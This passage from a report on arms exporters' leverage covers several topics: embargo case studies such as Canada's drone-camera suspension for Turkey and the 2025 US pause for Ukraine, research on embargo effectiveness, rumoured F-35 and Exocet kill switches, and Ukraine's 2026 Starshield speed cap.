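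Canada's leverage over Turkey was narrower, and came from a camera and targeting sensor made by L3Harris WESCAM, an Ontario company. Turkey used them in the Bayraktar TB2, a drone it had advertised as its own. In October 2020 Azerbaijan was using the drone against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed region in the Caucasus. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, said that the exports broke Canadian law, and on 5 October Canada's foreign minister suspended them, according to Bekdil (2020), in *Canadian block on drone parts shows Turkey’s defense industry still not independent*. Canada had already frozen new arms permits for Turkey in 2019 because of a Turkish offensive in Syria, but had exempted the cameras.

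The suspension came too late to affect the war, which Azerbaijan won about five weeks later with the drones it already had. Turkey's president had boasted that his country had cut its dependence on foreign weapons from 80 percent to 30 percent, but the drone still relied on a Canadian camera. By early November its maker was testing a Turkish camera to replace it. In April 2021 Canada cancelled the export permits after concluding that Turkey had passed the cameras to Azerbaijan in breach of its promises. The cancellation stopped further diversion of Canadian cameras. In 2024, once Turkey had approved Sweden's entry into NATO, Canada agreed to consider such exports again.

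### Eight days in March 2025

On 28 February 2025 Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. The Trump administration paused arms deliveries to Ukraine on 3 March and confirmed two days later that it had stopped sharing intelligence. It wanted Ukraine to commit to negotiating an end to the war with Russia.

Ukraine could have fought on for some time with the weapons in its depots, but its officers noticed the loss of American intelligence within days. American satellites and other sensors had helped Ukraine choose targets for long-range missiles and had given warning of Russian attacks. The administration also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images provided through an American government programme. Only a remote limit on the equipment itself, such as the 2026 speed cap on Starshield, is likely to do harm faster.

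Russian troops recaptured most of the territory Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region during those days and just after. Ukraine's position there had been worsening for weeks because Russian drones were hitting its main supply road, so the pause may have sped up the retreat more than it caused it.

Ukraine looked to its European allies, and France said it was supplying intelligence. No European country could replace all of the American satellites or provide many interceptors for the American-made Patriot batteries that shoot down Russian ballistic missiles. On 4 March Zelensky wrote that Ukraine was ready to negotiate. After talks in Saudi Arabia on 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States resumed weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing. Russia did not accept the ceasefire.

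| Cut-off | What the supplier withheld | When it hurt | What the buyer did | Did the supplier get its aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, 1975–78 | Arms, aid and parts | Within months | Halted American bases; got help from Europe | No |
| Iran, from 1979 | F-14 parts and missiles | Within a year | Stripped jets; smuggled and made parts | Iran freed the hostages, mainly for other reasons; its forces stayed weaker |
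| Pakistan, from 1990 | 28 F-16s and official supply of parts | Over several years | Bought French-designed and Chinese jets | No; it tested nuclear weapons |
| Turkey, from 2019 | F-35s and factory contracts | Contracts went by 2022; the lack of jets hurt later | Ordered other jets; developed its own | Protected the F-35 at once; the S-400s remain unsettled |
| Turkey, from 2020 | Canadian drone cameras | Too late for the war | Fitted a Turkish camera | Stopped further diversion, but did not affect the war |
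| Ukraine, March 2025 | Arms and intelligence | Within days | Sought European help; accepted a ceasefire proposal | Yes, in eight days |

Ukraine was fighting a war for survival, and nobody else could supply what it was losing. The demand was also relatively easy to meet, since agreeing to a ceasefire that Russia might well refuse was a much smaller concession than leaving Cyprus would have been for Turkey. The Stimson Center similarly argues that, in general, demands conflicting with a buyer's core interests push it towards other suppliers, while narrow demands are less likely to.

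Trust in the supplier may matter too. *The Risks and Rewards of Arms and Influence* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that a buyer's response to a cut-off depends on whether it has another source of weapons and whether it believes the supplier cares about its security. Combining these conditions gives four responses: giving in, bargaining, enduring the shortage, or changing suppliers. The dissertation finds that the theory fits several cut-offs of Iraq between 1958 and 1982 and of Pakistan between 1947 and 1981. Two countries are a small test, but the theory helps explain the later cases. In 1990, Pakistan could buy from China and had already learned not to count on Washington, which had cut it off during its 1965 war with India. It endured the shortage and bought elsewhere.

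### How well do embargoes work on average?

Famous cases may not be typical, so several researchers have studied larger sets of embargoes. They measure whether fewer weapons reach the target and, separately, whether the target changes its behaviour.

Embargoes reduce the flow of weapons, though by less than governments would like. Baronchelli (2021), in *Trade in Small Arms and Light Weapons*, used 79,245 records of trade between 9,275 pairs of countries and territories from 1990 to 2017 to compare trade under embargo with the normal trade predicted from economic, political and military factors. Embargoes cut the target's imports of small arms by 33 percent, so a country that would normally have imported $30 million worth of rifles and ammunition would import about $20 million worth. Trade records omit undeclared smuggling, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

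Klomp (2025), in *Can Arms Embargoes Stop the Weapon Transfers to Target States?*, combined more than 150 estimates from earlier studies. On average, embargoes had a weak but statistically significant effect on arms deliveries, though the effect varied widely. Compulsory, comprehensive embargoes imposed by several countries substantially reduced deliveries of major weapons, especially in the first year. This fits what Iran and Pakistan did. A buyer needs time to find smugglers or a new supplier, and it finds them more easily if only one country has stopped selling.

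Michael Brzoska's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (2008) examined 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005 and found that they succeeded less often in changing the target's policy than in changing its arms imports. *Putting teeth in the tiger* (Brzoska and Lopez, 2009) concluded that past embargoes by themselves had neither stopped wars nor changed the political behaviour of their targets.

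The most detailed look at behaviour comes from a 2007 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and Uppsala University. In it, Fruchart, Holtom and Wezeman, in *United Nations Arms Embargoes*, and two Uppsala colleagues examined all 27 compulsory UN arms embargoes imposed from 1990 to 2006. They sorted the embargoes by purpose and chose a measure of good behaviour for each group:

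- Six embargoes dealt with terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The researchers looked at what the target said and did about the UN's demands.
- Five tried to restore or support a legitimate government. They looked at political statements and at violence against civilians.
- Sixteen aimed to settle an armed conflict. They looked at battle violence and at whether the parties carried out peace agreements.

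The researchers scored the targets year by year, which gave 100 observations. In about a quarter of these, an embargo coincided with better behaviour. Some of that improvement may have had other causes. UN peacekeepers were present in 17 of the 27 cases, and in seven of the armed conflicts, behaviour improved after a sudden change of leader, as in Angola, where the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi died in February 2002. However, eight of the embargoes had little time to work, because the UN imposed them in the last three years of the study.

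UN embargoes can also favor the side that is already better armed. The 1991 embargo on the former Yugoslavia applied to everyone, but Serb forces already had much of the old army's equipment and the Bosnian government's forces did not. International patrols watched closely for violations, but several governments came to see the embargo as unfair and let weapons through. The United States eventually quietly accepted Iranian deliveries to the Bosnians.

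These results are only a rough guide to what happens when a jet's main supplier stops sending parts. Most of the UN's targets were governments or rebel groups in civil wars, and smugglers mainly brought them rifles and ammunition, which many countries make and which need little maintenance. A UN embargo also depends on the cooperation of many governments, including neighbours that may support one side. A supplier withholding parts that only it makes has far better control over their supply.

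*Arms as Influence* (Sislin, 1994) examined 191 attempts by the United States to influence other countries through arms between 1950 and 1992, and tested 16 factors that might explain success or failure. Success was more likely in the first half of the cold war, and when the United States offered a reward, tried to change the buyer's foreign policy, dealt with a civilian government or supplied a larger share of the buyer's weapons. Turkey in 1975 had a civilian government, relied on American arms and faced a demand about foreign policy, but it still resisted. The United States had offered no reward, and the first half of the cold war was over. The possible S-400 deal of 2026 does include a reward.

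The other study, an Oxford thesis called *Three articles on international economic coercion*, estimates that suspending foreign aid won concessions 44 percent of the time and economic sanctions did so 26 percent of the time. These results may partly apply to military aid, which is both money and weapons, but a government can stockpile weapons and strip them for parts, which it can't do with financial aid.

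Some American commentators think that Washington could use its leverage much more. In *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, Miller (2026) argues that military aid tends to influence partners most when it comes with conditions. In his view, American officials avoid conditions because they fear that partners will turn to China, Russia or Iran, and partners exploit this fear. The Stimson Center points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because if buyers could switch suppliers easily, selling them weapons would give the United States little influence in the first place.

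### The threats that worked

All of these studies have trouble with successes that leave no trace. In the mid-1970s South Korea agreed to buy a French plant that could have produced plutonium for a bomb. American officials warned in private that this would endanger the whole security relationship between the two countries, and in January 1976 South Korea dropped the plan. In July 2000 Israel cancelled the sale of a radar aircraft to China, after a member of Congress had proposed holding back $250 million of its American aid. Neither country suffered a cut-off, so a list of embargoes includes Pakistan's defiance over nuclear weapons and leaves out South Korea's retreat. (The South Korean warning also concerned American troops, so arms supply can't take all the credit.)

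Counting only embargoes could greatly understate how often suppliers get their way. In a hypothetical case, a supplier quietly warns 100 buyers and 70 back down. It cuts off the other 30, and six of those eventually give in. The embargoes succeed only 20 percent of the time, but the supplier gets its way with 76 of the 100 buyers. The 30 are also the buyers who care most about the issue or have the best alternatives, so their resistance reveals little about the rest.

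A supplier may have some leverage without giving a warning. Kinsella (1998), in *Arms Transfer Dependence and Foreign Policy Conflict*, hypothesized that arms deliveries make a country more aggressive, while dependence on the supplier restrains it because it might lose deliveries in the middle of a crisis. If that is right, part of the effect of dependence is that some attacks never take place.

Researchers at SIPRI and Uppsala made the most direct attempt to address the problem, by studying threats as well as embargoes. They found that the UN Security Council, or one of its five permanent members, publicly threatened an embargo 21 times between 1990 and 2006. The UN imposed one within a year in 16 of those cases. The targets' behaviour improved after only two of the threats. North Korea let weapons inspectors stay in 1993, and tension eased between Eritrea and Ethiopia in 2005, though it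 rose again the following year. Counting public threats therefore does little to improve the UN's record.

But many of these threats were weak. After nine of the 21, at least one permanent member kept supplying the target with arms, and in seven cases a permanent member openly opposed the embargo. The researchers considered only five of the threats credible. They left out private threats, which probably work best for a dominant supplier. Jadoon and Early's *Using the Carrot as the Stick* explains why such a supplier might be more persuasive. A supplier loses little by cutting aid compared with giving up trade, so the target has good reason to take the threat seriously, and the more aid the target receives, the more it stands to lose.

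The other studies address the problem less directly. Sislin's 191 cases improve on a list of embargoes by including promises and rewards as well as punishments, but they cover only attempts that left some public record. The Oxford thesis calculates success rates only for aid suspensions and sanctions that governments imposed, so it misses the threats that worked. The problem is somewhat different for trade flows. Embargoes often begin when a war does, just as the target most wants to buy weapons, so simply comparing imports before and after can make an embargo look useless when it has held back a surge. Baronchelli's method allows for some of this by including political and military factors.

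Correcting for hidden successes would raise the estimate of a supplier's overall leverage, perhaps by a lot, but not the estimate of its leverage over buyers that have already ignored a credible warning. The record of actual cut-offs is more relevant to a government deciding whether to carry out its threat, and apart from a few cases like Ukraine, that record is discouraging.

Better numbers would require evidence of private threats, most of which is in government archives. The Chicago dissertation uses declassified documents and other primary sources from six supplier countries to trace what officials said to each other during each cut-off. Governments can take decades to release such files, so researchers may not know for a long time how often private threats have worked in recent years.

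## Do exported weapons contain kill switches?

Some buyers fear that a supplier could not only withhold parts but also use a hidden switch to turn off a weapon it has sold. No public evidence shows that any exported fighter jet contains one. Some exported weapons do have built-in limits. Stories about secret switches have circulated for decades, based on anything from official records to an April Fool's joke.

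| Claim | Who made it | Response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear bombs in Europe need a code before anyone can arm them | US government, since the 1960s | Nobody disputes it | Documented |
| F-35s lose fighting value without American data and parts | Officials, auditors and analysts | Pentagon promises full support | Documented |
| The United States altered launchers for Ukraine to block longer-range missiles | Unnamed US officials, 2022 | Pentagon declined to discuss it | Strong press report |
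| A European company put a remote switch in chips for French weapons | Unnamed US contractor, 2008 | The magazine that reported it could not confirm it | Plausible, unproven |
| Israel used a hidden switch to blind Syrian radars | Bloggers and an unnamed industry source, from 2007 | Israel has not explained what happened | Plausible, unproven |
| France had codes that could disarm Exocet missiles | A French president, as his psychoanalyst recalled; an unnamed expert, 2022 | France and the manufacturer denied it | Unproven and unlikely |
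| The United States can switch off allied F-35s | Social media and press speculation, 2025 | Pentagon, Lockheed Martin, Belgium and Switzerland denied it | Unsupported |
| An American virus in a printer crippled Iraq's air defences | Two unnamed US officials, 1992 | Other writers traced it to a joke | Unsupported |

### The F-35 rumour of March 2025

The rumour that the United States can switch off an ally's F-35 predates 2025, but it spread widely in March of that year, after the Trump administration paused arms and intelligence for Ukraine. It seems to have begun on social media, according to a news article that the jet's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reposted on its website. Newspapers in Belgium, Switzerland, Germany and Britain then covered it. The Aviationist's *The F-35 ‘Kill Switch’* (2025) describes one version, in which the jet's eight million lines of code contain a hidden backdoor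 for remote deactivation.

Within days, officials began denying that exported F-35s could be disabled remotely. On 5 March General Frederik Vansina, Belgium's chief of defence, told a newspaper: "We have no indication that this is possible." Two days later the Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside, and that Switzerland needed no consent to use its weapons in its own defence. *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025) reports that Lockheed Martin referred journalists to both statements. On 18 March the Pentagon's F-35 Joint Program Office, which manages the jet for all its users, said "There is no kill switch", according to Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'*. Lockheed Martin has since called the claim a "false narrative" in *The F-35 Advantage*, a page on its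 website that also cites Britain's assurance that the British fleet operates independently.

None of this proves that there is no switch. General Vansina spoke only of what he had seen, and Switzerland had ordered F-35s but not yet received any. The Pentagon and Lockheed Martin are in a position to know, but they would have good reason to deny a switch if one existed. Inspecting the jet would not settle the question either. Jan Friso Groote, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, told the university's magazine that kill switches are very difficult to find. Cursor's *Kill switches* explains that chips have billions of components and no test can reliably reveal subtle hidden behaviour.

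The claim rests only on suspicion. In February 2026, *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) still described it as "completely unsubstantiated". *This Chip will Self-Destruct* (Kellerman) quotes the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whose sources told them that the F-35 had no such switch "per se". A secret switch would also be a poor choice for the United States. Russian or Chinese hackers who found it could ground a large part of NATO's air power, and the United States could probably use it only once, because every other buyer would then know about it. The United States can get much the same effect by withholding support, without that risk.

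### What the jet needs from the United States

Of everything an F-35 needs, its mission data file goes out of date fastest. The file is a library of the radars, missiles and other threats that the jet may meet. The jet's computer identifies the source of a signal by comparing it with the library. The file also helps the jet plot the route on which enemies are least likely to detect it. After a flight, crews review the recordings and specialists use them to improve the next version. An enemy can make part of the library wrong overnight by changing how its radar transmits.

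Most of this work takes place in the United States. The buyers pay the full cost of an American unit that programs and tests the files for them, but American policy forbids them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The Aviationist quotes the aviation journalist Bill Sweetman, who said the laboratory serving Australia, Canada and Britain had about 90 staff and argued that wartime updates must be rapid and frequent.

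The second dependence is on a computer network called ODIN (Operational Data Integrated Network), which is gradually replacing an older and much-criticised system called ALIS. Ground crews use it to plan maintenance, order parts, receive software and load mission data before a flight. Neither system connects to the jet's flight controls, according to The Aviationist, so losing access would not bring an aircraft down. Trevithick and Rogoway raise the possibility that the United States could disrupt a country's operations by sending harmful data through the network, but they do not know whether this is feasible. They point out that it would breach US contracts and might endanger other countries' jets.

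F-35 buyers have worried at least as much about what the jet's network sends to America. An Italian wing commander told The Aviationist in 2019 that to get a part from a warehouse abroad, he had to reveal that a jet was waiting for it, but he did not want other information to leave Italy. Two partner countries had threatened to quit the programme, according to Pentagon documents described in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here's why they didn't* (Insinna, 2019). Several countries paid for software that filters what they share.

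Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested in February 2026 that an owner could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone, removing the manufacturer's software restrictions. He gave no details. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) argues that the jet almost certainly accepts only software with the right cryptographic signature, much as an AI chip accepts only its maker's firmware. The details of the jet's software protections are classified, so this is an inference from how engineers normally protect such systems. Even a successful jailbreak would leave the Dutch without new mission data or parts.

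The third dependence is on parts, and it is deeper than usual because F-35 users draw on a common pool, with warehouses and repair depots around the world. The US government owns the parts until mechanics install them in a jet, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). An air force can therefore have a warehouse of spares nearby but only a small national stockpile. Many electronic components come in sealed boxes that only designated facilities may open, and maintaining the jet's radar-absorbing skin requires special equipment.

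### What would fail first

No country has yet lost support for F-35s it was already flying (Turkey's jets never left the United States), so any timetable for the effects of a cutoff is an estimate. Almost nothing would change on the first day, because pilots could still take off with the software and mission data they already had and fire missiles from their country's own stocks.

After that, the order would depend on whether the country was at war. In wartime the mission data would probably fail first, perhaps within days, as the enemy moved its air defences and changed its signals. The United States might also cut access to its satellite communications. Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense that jets without updates could still fly but that enemy air defences would be much more likely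 to shoot them down.

In peacetime an old data file does little harm, so the first visible sign would be jets waiting for parts. Cannibalising some jets for parts would hide the shortage for a while. Missing software updates would probably matter last. A jet with old software still works, but without new weapons and corrections it falls further behind the rest of the fleet every year.

Analysts disagree about how quickly an F-35 fleet would decline once cut off from support. The Aviationist predicts gradual erosion, while Trevithick and Rogoway think the fleet would quickly start to become unusable. Smuggling in parts was one way Iran kept its F-14s flying, but they consider this nearly impossible for the F-35. F-35 operators also draw spares from a shared pool, whereas Iran owned the spares it had bought, which suggests that an F-35 fleet would decline faster.

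An embargo would weaken Israel's F-35s more slowly than other buyers' jets, mostly through a lack of parts. Israel is the only country known to have negotiated the right to install its own software, operate outside ALIS and ODIN and carry out major overhauls itself. It also has a test jet for developing its version, the F-35I. It still needs parts from abroad, though it appears to have some extra sources, and it is among the countries that pay for the American mission data unit.

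The dependence is partly mutual, because British companies make important parts of every F-35, including the rear fuselage and the ejection seat. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the London think tank RUSI, estimates in *If there is a ‘kill switch’ in the F-35* (2025) that complete independence from the United States would take a decade of vast investment. He has also pointed out that a country relying on American satellites, targeting and munitions has bigger problems than its F-35 software. Suspicion of a kill switch nevertheless led Canada to review its order and discouraged Portugal from buying the jet.

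### American F-35s are short of parts too

The American fleet shows that the jet's support is fragile even when nobody cuts it off. GAO found that the share of time U.S. F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in 2025, while the share of time they could perform all of their missions fell from 38 to 25 percent.

In a review of its own performance, the F-35 Joint Program Office cited a shortage of spares and slow repairs, among other problems. It had underestimated for years how many parts the fleet would need, while the number of American F-35s grew from about 450 to more than 800. A 2025 study by the main contractor identified 48 parts, including the cockpit canopy, for which suppliers did not have enough capacity.

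Parts do not explain the whole decline. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 drop partly to new jets that arrived unable to carry out missions because their software was late, and partly to corrosion work. But these are also failures of support. Military mechanics cannot repair some of the corrosion without contractors because the Pentagon never obtained the technical data, so even the US Air Force depends on its supplier for some repairs.

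The F-35 programme wants to raise readiness from 44 percent to 80 percent by 2030 and estimates that this will cost $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend. Its officials expect readiness to fall before it improves. GAO's figures cover only American jets, so allied fleets may be doing better or worse, but they rely on the same factories and repair depots. An embargo would hit a fleet that could already be short of parts. It might be hard to predict how long that fleet could keep flying, because the Pentagon does not know exactly how many F-35 parts it has bought or where they all are.

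Buyers also depend on Washington for information about the F-35 programme. According to *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (Allison, 2026), the Pentagon has blocked the 2026 edition of the annual American report on F-35 production and modernisation, the first time in two decades that the report has not come out.

### The Exocet codes

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentina hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield with a French-made Exocet missile and killed 20 of its crew. The claim that France could have disarmed the missiles comes from two people, neither of whom is a strong source.

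Ali Magoudi, a Paris psychoanalyst, treated François Mitterrand while he was president of France. In a book published in 2005, Magoudi wrote that Mitterrand complained in a session on 7 May 1982 that Margaret Thatcher had threatened a nuclear attack on Argentina unless he gave her the secret codes that made the missiles France had sold Argentina "deaf and blind". Mitterrand said he had given in. According to Follain (2005), in *The Sphinx and the curious case of the Iron Lady's H-bomb*, Magoudi assured his publisher that the quotations were genuine but could not vouch for the truth of what Mitterrand had told him. The retired admirals who had run the Royal Navy during the war denied any plan for a nuclear attack.

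The second is an unnamed expert behind a 2022 front-page story in Britain's *Telegraph*, which alleged that France had hidden the existence of a kill switch from Britain. France and the missile's manufacturer denied that there was one, and senior members of Parliament called for an inquiry (LBC, 2022). *Learning to Let the Past Go* (2022), a post on the British defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, objects that the expert gave no evidence to any official inquiry in 40 years, and that the published government files contain nothing to support the story. A reader replied that a former French civil servant had confirmed the story, but gave no source.

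The dates also count against the story. If Britain had the codes by 7 May, as Mitterrand claimed, it got no obvious benefit from them. Argentine Exocets hit the supply ship Atlantic Conveyor on 25 May and the destroyer HMS Glamorgan on 12 June.

France helped Britain in other ways. Sir John Nott, the British defence secretary during the war, wrote in his memoirs that France had advised on how to counter the missiles, according to MercoPress' *Falklands Navy Chief faced dismissal* (2002). France also lent aircraft like Argentina's for British pilots to practise against. Follain reported that the most valuable help concerned the radar that guides an Exocet to its target, and this may be all that Mitterrand meant. A navy that knows how the radar works has a better chance of jamming it or luring the missile towards a decoy, which would leave the missile "deaf and blind" without any switch inside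 it. Every arms exporter has this power over its customers, because it can tell their enemies how its weapons work.

### The Iraqi printer and the Syrian radars

In 1992 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* quoted two unnamed senior American officials on a secret operation during the previous year's Gulf War. According to Tech Monitor's summary of the report, the National Security Agency had written a virus to disable the mainframe computer that coordinated Iraq's air defences, and agents in Jordan had put a chip containing it into a French-built printer bound for Baghdad. The story closely resembled an April Fool's joke that the computer magazine *InfoWorld* had published on 1 April 1991. By 2003 official studies of the war's lessons had included the story, and *U.S. News* still stood by it, according to StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2003). It was never very plausible, since a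 mainframe sends text to a printer and would not normally run a program that the printer sent back.

In September 2007 Israeli jets bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in north-eastern Syria, and a supposedly advanced Syrian radar gave no warning. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) describes bloggers' speculation that the radar's ordinary commercial microprocessors contained a backdoor that let someone shut it down by sending a code. Early accounts pointed instead to sophisticated jamming, according to *Old Trick Threatens the Newest Weapons*, a 2009 *New York Times* article. The kill-switch theory gained weight only later, through an unnamed source in the European industry. Israel admitted the raid in 2018 but has not explained what happened to the radar. Jamming, which air forces use routinely, would be enough to explain it.

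Adee also quoted an anonymous American defence contractor, who said that a European chip maker had recently built a remotely accessible kill switch into its processors. He said French companies had used these processors in military equipment so that France could disable it if it fell into hostile hands. IEEE Spectrum, which published her article, could not confirm this. The claim could be true, since the motive makes sense and the engineering is feasible, but the contractor is its only source. Nine years later, Modern Diplomacy's *The Programmable Diplomatic Kill Switch* (2017) repeated it as fact.

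### Locks and limits that suppliers really built

The best-documented lock is on American nuclear weapons. By 1960 the United States had put many of them at allied bases in Europe, in some cases with little more than an American sentry to stop the host country's forces from using them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for these weapons. The locks, called permissive action links, stop anyone from arming the bomb until an authorised person enters the right code. Later versions stop accepting codes after a few wrong attempts.

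Unlike the rumoured switches, these locks are known to the allies. The weapons also remain American property and, as Trevithick and Rogoway note, stay in American custody until just before an approved use, even when an allied F-35 is to carry them. The United States does not have to send a signal to a distant weapon to stop it, because the weapon is locked by default and won't work until someone supplies a code. The lock has no further role once the bomb is unlocked and in the air.

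In December 2022, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered the 20 HIMARS rocket launchers it had sent to Ukraine. Unnamed American officials told the newspaper that the changes prevented the launchers from firing longer-range missiles such as ATACMS, which can reach about 300 kilometres. The rockets Ukraine was receiving could reach about 80. The Biden administration feared that Ukraine might strike targets inside Russia and widen the war. A Pentagon spokesman declined to discuss how the launchers were set up.

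The United States had not given Ukraine any ATACMS at that time, so the alteration mainly guarded against Ukraine getting them from another country. It was not a kill switch, because the launchers still fired their usual rockets and the limit worked without anyone sending a command. In October 2023 Ukraine fired ATACMS supplied by the United States, so by then at least some of its launchers could use them, which suggests that a supplier can reverse such a limit.

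Less dramatically, foreign customers often get a model with shorter range or fewer functions, as Thin Pinstriped Line notes.

### Should exported weapons have kill switches?

Some people have argued for openly building kill switches into exported weapons. The idea came up in 2011, when NATO countries were considering whether to arm Libya's rebels, according to AFP's *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (2011). Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies the internet, developed it in 2014 in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. That summer, the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and three army divisions' worth of American equipment, including tanks and helicopters. It used some of the weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish troops.

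Zittrain's simplest design was an expiry date. A tank or missile would keep working only if it received a digitally signed renewal, which a satellite would send as a matter of course unless someone had stolen the weapon. In a post on the technology site Slashdot, apparently by Zittrain, the suggested interval is about six months, with the option of typing the code in by hand. (The post also cites the Exocet codes as a reported precedent, so the old story was still doing some work.)

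An enemy who found a weapon's kill switch could disable a whole army. In a Popular Science interview, *Should Tanks Be More Like iPhones?*, Zittrain replied that an expiry date reverses this danger, because the most a hacker could do is forge a renewal and keep a stolen weapon running. This protects against false shut-off commands, but an enemy could also jam the renewal signal until the weapons expired. Longer renewal intervals make that harder.

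A long renewal interval, however, would leave thieves plenty of time. ISIS took the Mosul Dam about two months after it took the city. If the captured tanks had needed renewal every six months, on dates spread evenly through the year, only about a third would have stopped working by then. Weekly renewal would have stopped nearly all of them, but an Iraqi crew out of contact for a week would also have lost the use of its tank. Zittrain acknowledged that armies have good reason to fear this kind of failure. Tanks start without a key because crews lose keys in battle, and armies accept the resulting risk of theft.

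He also accepted that someone who physically has a weapon can probably break its lock eventually. He thought locks should be judged by how much time and effort that takes, and that one that holds for a few months may be worth having. The United States already relies on something similar when it sends missiles with batteries that expire and are hard to replace.

Lost sales are the hardest objection to answer. Zittrain granted that many buyers would go elsewhere, though for some the United States might be the only willing seller. He argued that buyers may already suspect secret switches, and a disclosed one would at least let them know the terms. He offered three options for who would control the switch. If the buyer held it, Iraq could have disabled the tanks that ISIS captured, and would have had little reason to object. If the American government held it, it could also stop Iraq from using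 its own tanks, which a buyer would fear. The third option was to require a vote of the UN Security Council, where Russia or China could veto most uses.

A switch held by the buyer addresses theft but not misuse by the buyer, such as the air strikes in Yemen. A switch held by the supplier could address both, but the buyer would have to trust the supplier not to change its mind in the middle of a war.

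Zittrain also acknowledged that governments might send more weapons if they believed they could turn them off. If thieves then learned to defeat the switches, the world would be worse off than before. He proposed switches only for larger weapons, because the world already has so many rifles that locking new ones would make little difference.

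## When have suppliers remotely disabled equipment they had sold?

Since 2022, suppliers have several times remotely disabled equipment they had sold, and the evidence is much better than for the Exocet codes or the Iraqi printer. The most serious military case involved a satellite service rather than a weapon. In civilian cases, someone remotely locked stolen farm machines, a Chinese manufacturer's solar inverters stopped working in countries where it had not approved their sale, and hackers found hidden locks in Polish trains.

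### The speed cap on Starshield

A satellite terminal lets a drone send video to its pilot and receive commands far beyond ordinary radio range. According to *Starshield systems are owned and controlled by the US government* (Mukhina, 2026), ordinary Starlink terminals on drones lose their connection at about 160 kilometres per hour, so faster drones need Starshield. On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukraine's Starshield terminals also began losing their connection at high speed.

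At first the problem was worse than a cap of 160 kilometres per hour. The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions* describes reports from a Ukrainian corps in the south whose drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a drone travels 300 to 670 metres before its pilot can correct its course. Pilots could slow down, but that made the drones easier to shoot. Some medium-range strike drones need high speed just to take off.

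By the next evening, terminals were working again at speeds of up to 160 kilometres per hour, but the shutdown continued for crews flying faster drones. Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told the Associated Press that the shutdown lasted one day and that his unit lost drones and failed some missions (*What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces*, 2026).

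Crews of interceptors, small drones that ram Russian attack drones, were the worst affected. Russia's standard propeller-driven Shahed flies at roughly 185 kilometres per hour, so an interceptor limited to 160 cannot catch it from behind, and the crew can only try to hit it head-on. Jet-powered Shaheds are much faster. Cook reports that Ukraine's prime minister said Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 of those in November, twelve times as many as in August.

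*Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says* (Ravid, 2026) reported that on 24 October the Ukrainian defence ministry was recording stable connections above 400 kilometres per hour. The speed cap had lasted ten days. On 12 November, *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* (Zoria, 2026) reported its return. President Zelensky said the new limits applied along the whole front line and over occupied territory, and that Russian drones had already hit targets because interceptors could not reach them in time. He linked the cap to successful attacks on electrical substations.

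Zelensky's claims are hard to check, and Ukraine has an interest in making the harm sound serious. Andrii Biletskyi, a Ukrainian corps commander, said that the October changes had affected military operations only briefly and that civilians suffered more. His view is consistent with Zelensky's, since interceptors mostly protect cities and power stations. The new cap was still in force in mid-November.

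### Who ordered the cap?

There are at least three accounts of who was responsible in October, and none of them has won out.

Musk said that any limit on Starshield came from the American military, and ultimately from the president. But administration officials told the news site Axios that the government did not control SpaceX and had ordered nothing.

On 15 October two American officials and one Western official said that the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine had come from inside the White House, and that Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service had to be slowed. They did not name who made the decision. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) also quotes a senior American official who said that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else did. One Ukrainian official said that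 those who called Washington for an explanation were told it was a White House decision. The White House spoke of a "technical malfunction", according to h.ua's news digest *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

Five days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also attributed the decision to him. According to Meduza's *Did Trump know Musk was about to restrict Ukraine's military Starlink service?* (2026), the *Journal* said that Musk and Trump had discussed it afterwards, and some sources said they had also spoken beforehand. Trump denied that the White House was involved and that he had spoken to Musk.

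These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because SpaceX's engineers almost certainly carried out any deliberate cap, whoever asked for it. The cap could also have been a mistake. It matched the limit on ordinary Starlink, and wrongly classifying Ukraine's military terminals as civilian would have had much the same effect. But the timing makes an accident harder to believe. Washington was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, because Trump blamed the attacks for high fuel prices before the November elections, and American officials had threatened to withhold warnings of missile launches.

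SpaceX gave the technical explanation again in November, according to Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington, cited in RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*. Zelensky did not believe it. It would be odd for a fault to follow the front line and the edge of occupied territory, but SpaceX sets its coverage area by area, so an error in the map could produce that pattern.

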